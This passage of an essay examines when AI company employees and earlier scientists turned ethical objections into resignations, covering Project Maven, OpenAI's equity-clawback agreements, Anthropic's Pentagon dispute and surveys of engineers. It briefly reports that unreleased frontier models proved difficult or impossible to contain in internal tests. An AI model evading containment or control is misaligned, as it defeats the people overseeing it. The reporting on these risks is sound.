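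Agreement requires trust, and Zarkesh thinks the argument makes trust harder. A company that justifies its work by the dangers of its rivals has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. As Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work was doing harm. Rotblat had also joined a project because of what a rival might build, and he left when he learned that the rival was not building it. Anthropic's leaders have not had to decide whether to stop under those conditions, because their rivals are still building.

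## When have AI company employees turned objections into refusals?

Unlike a founder, an employee who objects to what an AI company builds usually can't change it and can decide only whether to keep helping. Employees' protests are easier to count than founders' doubts, because petitions list the people who object. Figures from Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2024 and several companies in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how many employees objected with how many left.

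### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed video from military drones. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell more to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene said Google was not making weapons, but many employees were unconvinced because the military could use the analysis to choose targets.

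By May 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees had signed an internal petition for the company to cancel its Project Maven contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work (Gizmodo, 2018). Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty had signed.

The Next Web counted about a dozen resignations, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number in the dozens. Gizmodo called them the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Besides objecting to the contract, one employee who resigned had become "less and less impressed with the response" to employees' concerns. Managers' handling of the objections therefore seems to have driven out some people who might have stayed to argue.

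On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The petitioners had asked for immediate cancellation, so they got most of what they wanted, but nine months later. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) assured customers that Google would keep supporting the military in other ways. That October Google decided not to bid for another Pentagon contract. Fortune (2018) reported that the company doubted whether the work would fit its principles, but also disliked the bidding terms.

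This protest came closer than any other by AI workers to the outcome "project halted or limited", but it mainly changed who did the work, not whether it was done. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. The argument that others will replace those who refuse was therefore right about the technology, as it had been about missile-defence money at universities.

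### Google returns to military work

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons from its public principles, less than seven years after making it. In the spring of 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

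Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. That was roughly one employee in 200, at a company that had more than doubled in size since 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called it "shameful". Google told staff that it was proud to work with the military. Nolan's account, from early May, mentions no resignations over the deal.

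Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, offered two reasons why Google gave way in 2018 but held firm in 2026. Layoffs across the industry had made people more afraid of losing their jobs, and Google had learned from Maven and closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organize. Google had also fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not even heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it. The drop from one in 20 to one in 200 may therefore be due more to ignorance and fear than to a change in employees' beliefs.

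Google's managers could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose only a contract, but by 2026 the government could also retaliate against a company that refused, as it had just done to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's safety researchers leave

The objectors at OpenAI in 2024 were protesting about the company's own main product rather than a customer. They thought the company was neglecting the product's dangers, and many of them had the job of reducing those dangers.

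In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team within days.

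Others had already left, and more followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune in August that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and now had about 16. If he was right, nearly half had left. That is a far higher rate than at Google, but it includes people who left for ordinary reasons and some whom OpenAI dismissed. The rates also cover different groups. Most of Google's 4,000 petitioners had nothing to do with Maven and could object to it without disliking their own jobs, while a safety researcher who decides that the company ignores safety research no longer sees a purpose in the job.

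### The price of criticism

When employees left OpenAI, the company put pressure on them to keep quiet about why. Kelsey Piper uncovered the method in two articles for Vox in May 2024. It worked like this:

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's future value. An employee earned the stake gradually, and the part already earned was "vested".
2. On leaving, the employee received a release to sign. It contained a promise, without a time limit, never to criticize OpenAI.
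3. The release also forbade the employee to reveal that this promise existed.
4. Someone who did not sign within 60 days could lose all their vested equity, or lose the chance to sell it.

For many people the equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and estimated his own equity at about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal was as clear a costly signal as Brian Acton's at WhatsApp, and a much bigger sacrifice relative to his household's wealth.

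These agreements also distort the evidence about remorse. A researcher who resigned in disgust and signed would have looked the same to the public as one who left for family reasons. A count of public statements by former OpenAI staff before May 2024 would have missed her. The bias was worst among those with the most equity, who had often built the most.

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper's second article reproduced company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. Kokotajlo kept his stake, though he could not have known he would when he refused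 to sign.

OpenAI gave in quickly on the agreements partly because dropping the clause did not delay a product and keeping it would have made recruiting harder.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter, which Hinton and Bengio endorsed, asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

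Seven of the 11 OpenAI signers (64%) had already left the company. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.3% of petitioners who left Google, because former employees organized the OpenAI letter and most current ones would have been afraid to sign. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neither figure gives the true rate at which objectors leave, since an internal petition reaches mostly people who stay and a letter by ex-employees reaches mostly people who have left.

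The letter's signers asked for protection for people who speak out, and lawmakers have since written some of those protections into whistleblower statutes. The signers did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and OpenAI continued to do so. The company had released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced their departures, and it released its first "reasoning" model that September.

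OpenAI's staff had more power than these departures suggest. In November 2023, after the board removed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign unless he returned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and almost nobody had to leave. The staff had used their power to restore a chief executive whose approach to safety led some researchers to quit six months later.

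### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic itself refused to give the Pentagon the right to "all lawful use" of its model, Claude, and many employees of rival companies supported the refusal. Anthropic already worked with the military and wanted to continue, but it insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

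The talks collapsed at the end of February. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and had previously applied only to foreign companies. The Pentagon told the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours after the talks failed, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. The military replaced one supplier with another the same day, which supports the replacement argument.

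Employees at both OpenAI and Google had been pressing their companies to side with Anthropic. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to refuse the same two uses of AI. It grew quickly:

- More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
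- By 10 March there were nearly 900.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, with the same demands, The Decoder reported. Dean later joined more than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, but a chief scientist who sides with a competitor against the government still exposes his employer to some risk.

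Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics since November 2024, is the only person known to have resigned from the company over the deal at that time. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorization, "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was criticizing the haste of the decision more than working for the military. If OpenAI's share of the signatures stayed at about 12%, as in Engadget's count, around 100 of its employees signed the letter, so the one known resignation equals about 1% of that number.

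The protest won some concessions, though customers were also boycotting ChatGPT. Altman apologized for the deal, admitted it looked "sloppy and opportunistic," and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Based on the published evidence, OpenAI's contract limits surveillance more firmly than the one Google signed some weeks later.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,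 and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence of restraint, judged by what the company gave up. It lost contracts, and any company that sells to the Pentagon had a reason to drop Claude. But the restraint covered only two uses of a model that Anthropic continued to improve and sell. The refusal also did not ruin the company, which sold shares to the public that November.

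### Who resigned in 2026, and why?

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI within days of each other in February 2026 and publicly explained why. News stories often grouped them together, but the researchers had different reasons for leaving.

Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic before he left. His letter to colleagues, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, became famous for the line "The world is in peril". AI was only one of several crises he meant. He praised the company and said he had achieved what he wanted there, but he also wrote that he and the organization had both often struggled to act on their values. He had set out his concerns in more detail in internal documents, which a confidentiality agreement kept him from sharing. Moral unease clearly played a part in his decision, as did a wish for a different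 life.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI after two years, as the company began to test adverts in ChatGPT. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times. She did not think adverts were wrong in themselves, but people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, troubles and beliefs, and she feared that OpenAI would come under growing pressure to exploit what it knew. She compared the company to Facebook, which had made privacy promises and then eroded them. Her complaint is the most specific of the three (Sharma, Hitzig and Kalinowski) and the easiest for outsiders to check over time.

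Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His post had over 115 million views within days.

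Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay for six before any of their equity vests. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes him saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have been very profitable. However, he still owned equity in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in AI.

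He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it do so later. Like the biologists who stopped their experiments, he acted because he feared what would happen in the future.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI usually releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson objected that the systems had become too dangerous for this approach, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits…* (2026).

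Some people leave with far less publicity. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the same time as Coxon but did not say why until December, when he wrote that he was no longer confident the world was better for the company's existence. For three months, his departure looked like an ordinary change of job. A member of Anthropic's brand team, who signs as Mello, cited job losses, data centres and damage to the climate as reasons for leaving in *Saying Goodbye*. Mello still believed in the company's vision of the future and promised to root for it, but felt that "the price that will be paid along the way" was too high.

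### Where did they go?

Quitting an AI company over an objection clearly counts as restraint only when the person leaves AI development altogether rather than taking their skills to a competitor.

| Person | Company they left | What they did next | Still developing AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI | No |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Led safety research at Anthropic | Yes, at a competitor |
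| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines | Yes, at competitors |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to write, coach and perhaps study poetry | No, if he kept to his plan |

Leike's case shows why the line is hard to draw. He does much the same work as before, and it is meant to make AI safer. But his research also helps Anthropic sell better models, and his reputation helps it recruit. He changed employers because he thought another company would take the work more seriously, which is reasonable but is not stopping. Schulman also said he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on safety research, and he left after about six months.

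VKTR listed other people who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, went to OpenAI, and two colleagues left to "start something new". None of them appears to have left in protest, but a count of departures that omitted reasons and destinations would have grouped them with Sharma.

### Signing and leaving

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government, in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By September more than 1,300 people had signed.

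Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses, which takes less courage than petitioning against a contract. The signers also accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the statement was policy advocacy, like the 2023 letters.

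With these lists, one can estimate how often people who signed something also left:

| Protest | Signers | Known to have resigned on moral grounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition against Maven, Google, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | About 12 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI staff only, 2026 | About 100 (estimated) | 1 | 1% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic staff only, 2026 | 533 | 2 (Coxon and Zarkesh) | 0.4% |
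| "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI staff only, 2026 | 330 | 1 (Robinson) | 0.3% |

Some people in the third column may not have signed, so these figures are ratios between two groups, not true rates. Even if journalists missed nine resignations for every one they found, at least 90% of the objectors in each row would still have stayed. In the 2019 British survey, the share who had left was 18%, but that figure covers whole careers and did not depend on workers telling the press.

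Ordinary turnover makes it hard to tell whether signing the petition predicts leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of Google's staff leave in a normal year. About 400 of the 4,000 petitioners would then have left within a year even without Maven. If their unease had raised the rate to 12%, 480 would have left, or 1.2 times as many. Nobody outside the company would have noticed the 80 extra departures, although that is nearly seven times the dozen that reporters heard about. Google could check whether signers left at a higher rate by comparing its personnel records with the names on the petition, but it has not published any such comparison.

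### What have staff done since the November report?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources described these models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

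Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the best models inside the company and release only products built with them. This would be a much weaker restraint than a halt in training, because the company would still build the models and use them in its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

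Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But named employees had said similar things in September. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

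By early December no staff letter, walkout or wave of resignations had publicly followed the November report. The clearest changes came from management. On 30 November Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Those employees have changed research direction, at least for now, but nobody has asked whether they had any doubts. They may include engineers who think the danger is exaggerated as well as engineers who are very worried about it.

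Training had been due to start in November, and Anthropic mentioned the postponement in its reply to Axios, so the Axios report did not cause the delay. Employees' fears may still have contributed. Other explanations are possible, and Wright (2026) notes in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that critics were questioning the company's motives. The delay could be extended in January, which would be better evidence of restraint than the original six weeks.

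Work has also resumed quickly after earlier pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, and on 28 August it began training a new model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### The case for staying

Hubinger and Marks work in an industry that they believe might kill everyone. They have a serious argument for doing so. Someone has to find out how to control these models, and only the companies' own researchers can study the most powerful ones. If everyone who worried about safety left Anthropic, the company would continue under people who worried less.

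Senior researchers can also change what a company does. The best of them are so hard to replace that they have unusual leverage over their employers, far more than Tristan Harris ever had at Google. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) credits them with a good deal of influence. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that opposed AI regulation after some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticized it. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting state laws towards supporting some, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

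Some of the evidence for this influence comes from people who want to believe in it. OpenAI told Curi that its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also under pressure from public opinion and a string of accidents, and might have changed course anyway. The gains so far are mostly in what the company supports politically, and none required it to stop building something.

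Employees' influence from inside also lasts only while the employer tolerates it. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer. But even if the company was entirely in the right, a junior researcher with doubts would probably be more careful afterwards.

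Employees who stay can also change their views without noticing. Zarkesh described such a shift at Anthropic. At first, staff debated whether the company should do research on making models more capable at all. Later, the company aimed to keep up with the leaders without pushing ahead of them. By the time he left, many colleagues treated AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing. Each step was small enough to accept for someone who had accepted the one before. Zarkesh said his own view changed sharply only after he had left and no longer spent his days among people who agreed with one another. An employee who means to stay only under certain conditions could guard against this by writing the conditions down in advance and showing them to a friend outside the company.

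Albert Hirschman, the economist who contrasted exit (leaving an organization) with voice (objecting from within), argued that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics just when it needs them. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers in this way, which left those who remained with fewer allies in later disputes.

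Coxon's resignation suggests that resignations and objections from current employees can work together. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, and the public had mostly ignored them. This time Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what he had written, under their own names and while still employed, so Anthropic could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee of four months. Public attention to the risk then surged. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how it rose further when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

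## Which organizational conditions turned unease into action?

Millions of people read Jacob Coxon's reasons for quitting Anthropic, but most engineers who object to their work have no such audience. They write software for insurers, lenders or defence contractors, and what they do about their doubts depends a good deal on their finances and their employer.

### What engineers did about their concerns

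In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. Most interviewees were contractors, supplied software to other businesses or worked outside the technology industry, and only one worked at a large technology company. Participants volunteered because they had something to tell, so the study cannot show how often engineers act on their concerns, but it gives much better evidence of what these engineers did and what got in their way.

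The engineers worried most often about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, but the subject of a concern mattered less than how much of the company's business it called into question.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in software that simulates construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data-entry mistake |
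| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms equipment that seemed to serve government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because the product was already in use |
| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting |

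A company usually wants its bugs fixed, so an engineer who reports one is helping. The payday lender's engineer would have had to ask the founders to close down, which he said was "not really a concern you can raise". Unease about nuclear weapons or superintelligence is also harder to raise than a bug, because no fix to the product would remove it.

Some engineers got their way by giving managers practical reasons. A researcher who disliked a project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, told his managers that the team was too small for it. He steered the project towards verification, an easier task that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others refused without saying so. An engineer whose employer wanted to get round spam filters deliberately built a poor version, and another only pretended to finish a task. A historian would miss the restraint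 in all three cases, because the employers' records would show a staffing problem and some bad code.

Open refusal worked for some people. One man on a hospital software project told his manager that the manager would have to discipline or fire him before he would put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Another company let anyone opt out of military projects.

Respondents usually resigned only after other attempts had failed, and resigning did not always stop the work. One respondent whose client hired someone else thought he might have done better to take the contract and do it badly. But another contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he left. Many found it easier to turn down a job offer than to leave a job.

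### What limited them

Asked what had made it harder to act, one survey respondent wrote "Money." Others mentioned children, medical conditions and high prices. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse, and one no longer needed his salary because his father had died and left him life insurance money.

An engineer on an H-1B visa, an American work permit tied to an employer, has to find another job quickly after losing one or leave the country. One interviewee said he would quit only with a new job already arranged.

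Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Hostile and hierarchical managers discouraged objections, as one would expect, and easy access to executives encouraged them. But some engineers found it harder to object to a boss they liked. One found it easier to object when he worked remotely, because he cared less about the opinion of a manager he rarely met.

A manager who shared an engineer's concern might still reject a fix that took too much work. One engineer, told to add location tracking to an app for employees, proposed turning the tracking off whenever an employee left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work. Contractors were under particular pressure to please clients, who could take their business elsewhere.

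Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need the power to fix problems more than they need help spotting them. This is convincing for the people they studied, but the survey was for people who had already spotted a problem, so it was bound to find few who had trouble noticing one. The AI developers who left moral questions to "the actual experts" may have needed help spotting problems too.

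### How often do people speak up?

*Who Speaks for Ethics?*, the survey of 217 software practitioners, gives some rates for objections inside companies. Of the 217, 123 (57%) said their employer's software raised ethical concerns, and only they answered the main questions about speaking up. Among them:

- 19% rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
- 25% rarely or never felt able to intervene.
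- 27% said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

Most people who saw a problem told someone senior about it at least occasionally. This fits the British survey, in which only a tenth of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision did nothing. Speaking up is common, but fewer people go on to hold back from the work itself. In answer to a separate question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. They were not asked whether they had agreed.

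Practitioners who spoke up more often tended to say that doing so changed the product (a correlation of 0.59). Persistence may work, or people may stop objecting once they learn that nobody listens. Widder and colleagues interviewed a man who fits the second explanation. He became cynical after a client and a manager dismissed his concerns, and he tried not to get too involved in later jobs.

Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that doing so had influenced the product. These results are surprising if people with less secure positions have more to lose by objecting. But the two largest groups in the sample, with about 60 people each, were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the survey cannot separate the effects of sex and race from differences between workplaces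 in, say, Europe and Africa.

Market pressure also seemed to matter. Fourteen of the 22 people whose teams put deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose teams put investors first. These groups are small, but the pattern matches what interviewees told Widder and colleagues.

Neither study measured how often employers retaliate, though Widder and colleagues recorded some cases. A director in the aid sector told one interviewee that a contract prevented dismissal but that the interviewee's career there was "pretty much over". Retaliation is hard to count because employers and employees rarely agree on why someone lost a job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI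 said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Her colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had invented a pretext or she had mistaken an ordinary dismissal for revenge, and that kind of uncertainty may be enough to keep people quiet.

### Somewhere else to work

An objector who can earn a living elsewhere gives up less by refusing. Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos partly because the University of Liverpool wanted him back. The engineers' accounts of savings and visas support this, as does a war-simulation developer's complaint that the experience appealed mainly to other companies in that field.

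But a safe job elsewhere doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse. Hans Bethe returned to Los Alamos to work on the hydrogen bomb even though he could have stayed at Cornell, where he was a professor.

### Colleagues known to agree

People who think no one else shares their concerns expect to face the consequences of objecting alone, and computer science students underestimated how many of their peers shared theirs. Once objectors find one another, they can also threaten to leave together, which a manager will take more seriously than one resignation. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees used a company's staff directory to find people with similar worries and start a reading group. Another tried to organize a union but had to do it by himself.

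Seeing colleagues commit can work well, as it did for the physicists who pledged to refuse missile-defence money and could see how many of their department had joined them. The AI workers who signed the July 2026 petition almost certainly knew that others were worried, yet very few are known to have left. Their petition asked the government to act, whereas the physicists had promised to refuse money themselves. Having many worried colleagues may even make it easier to stay, because the company then seems to be in good hands.

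### A body that can stop everyone

A scientist who stops alone may lose the discovery to a rival. A funder or government can remove that risk by stopping both. When the American government halted funding for some gain-of-function experiments in 2014, it stopped researchers who saw nothing wrong with their work as well as any who had doubts.

This is the most reliable way to get restraint, but it also breaks the link between restraint and remorse.

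Such a body is also not always necessary. Scientists seem to have kept to the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments under pressure from colleagues alone, though the moratorium was short.

### Little already invested

Money and years already spent on a project are gone whether or not it continues, so in theory they should not affect the decision. In practice, people find it painful to conclude that they have wasted a decade. Past investment also tends to bring future rewards, such as unvested shares or a grant due for renewal, and it is reasonable to care about those.

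Most of the physicists who signed the pledge had never worked on missile defence and had little to abandon. Joseph Redmon had more to abandon, because his reputation rested on the object-detection software he stopped developing. But he was young and had no company or laboratory to keep going.

### Few rivals able to take over

The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is weakest when few others can. One contractor told Widder and colleagues that a project had probably ended when the contractor left, because nobody else on it could develop software to a serious standard. No group is known to be building a mirror bacterium, so the scientists who gave up the idea may have delayed the creation of one.

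Google let its Project Maven contract lapse even though Amazon and Microsoft could take over the drone analysis, and did. Its employees wanted no part in the technology but had not demanded that the Pentagon give it up, so the existence of a rival was irrelevant to their aim.

### Freedom to speak

Objectors need a way to talk to each other to find out who agrees with them. Google's staff organized against Maven partly through internal mailing lists, many of which the company had closed by the time of its 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Employees can often speak more freely after they leave. In October 2026 the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing alongside representatives of the large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

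Employees who stay can be unsure what they are allowed to tell outsiders. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports the company's statement that a thorough investigation found that the three researchers it fired that month had breached "clear policies" on sensitive information. The researchers say they believed they had stayed within their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside group evaluating the company. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch helps whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side. But if people whose work involved talking to outsiders could misjudge what they were allowed to say, other employees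 will probably say less.

Forbidding people to speak does not always stop them from acting. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to explain why he was leaving, and Rotblat left anyway. Freedom to speak could even reduce resignations, since employees who can object inside the company have less need to leave.

### The cases together

The table marks a condition "yes" only if it clearly held when the people concerned made their decision. Several entries are judgement calls.

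| Case | Other livelihood | Colleagues agreed | Body able to halt work | Little invested | Few rivals | Free to speak | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chicago petition signers, 1945 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bethe, 1950–52 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
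| Professors who signed the missile-defence pledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Industry scientists who wrote to Congress about missile defence | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| American gain-of-function researchers, 2014–17 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, by order |
| Acton, 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by the company |
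| Redmon, 2020 | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adamala, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| AI workers' petition, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No, with a few exceptions |

Somebody held back in nine of the 14 cases. Another livelihood was clearly available in seven of those nine, compared with two of the five in which the work went on. The figures for freedom to speak are the same. These differences could be due to chance, since randomly shuffling the outcomes among the 14 cases would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about one time in five.

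Agreement among colleagues, by contrast, was more common in the failures (four of five) than in the successes (five of nine). This doesn't show that allies discourage people from acting, because the historical record is selective. Historians record a petition because many people signed it, even if none of them stopped work, but they usually record a lone objector only if that person left.

Even an unbiased set of 14 cases could not separate the effects of six conditions. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The conditions also tend to occur together. The DNA researchers had five of the six, and nobody can say which of those were necessary. Anyone who knows how a case ended is also tempted to see the conditions that would explain the outcome.

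The two groups of scientists who opposed missile defence offer a fairer comparison. They shared many doubts about the programme at the same time, and both spoke publicly. The professors, who had other work and little at stake, promised to refuse the programme's money. Scientists in industrial and government laboratories might have had to resign to keep such a promise, and they wrote to Congress instead. This difference, together with what the engineers told Widder and colleagues, makes having another livelihood the best supported of the six conditions. However, the professors gave up less, so their promise is weaker evidence of conviction.

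### What the law protects

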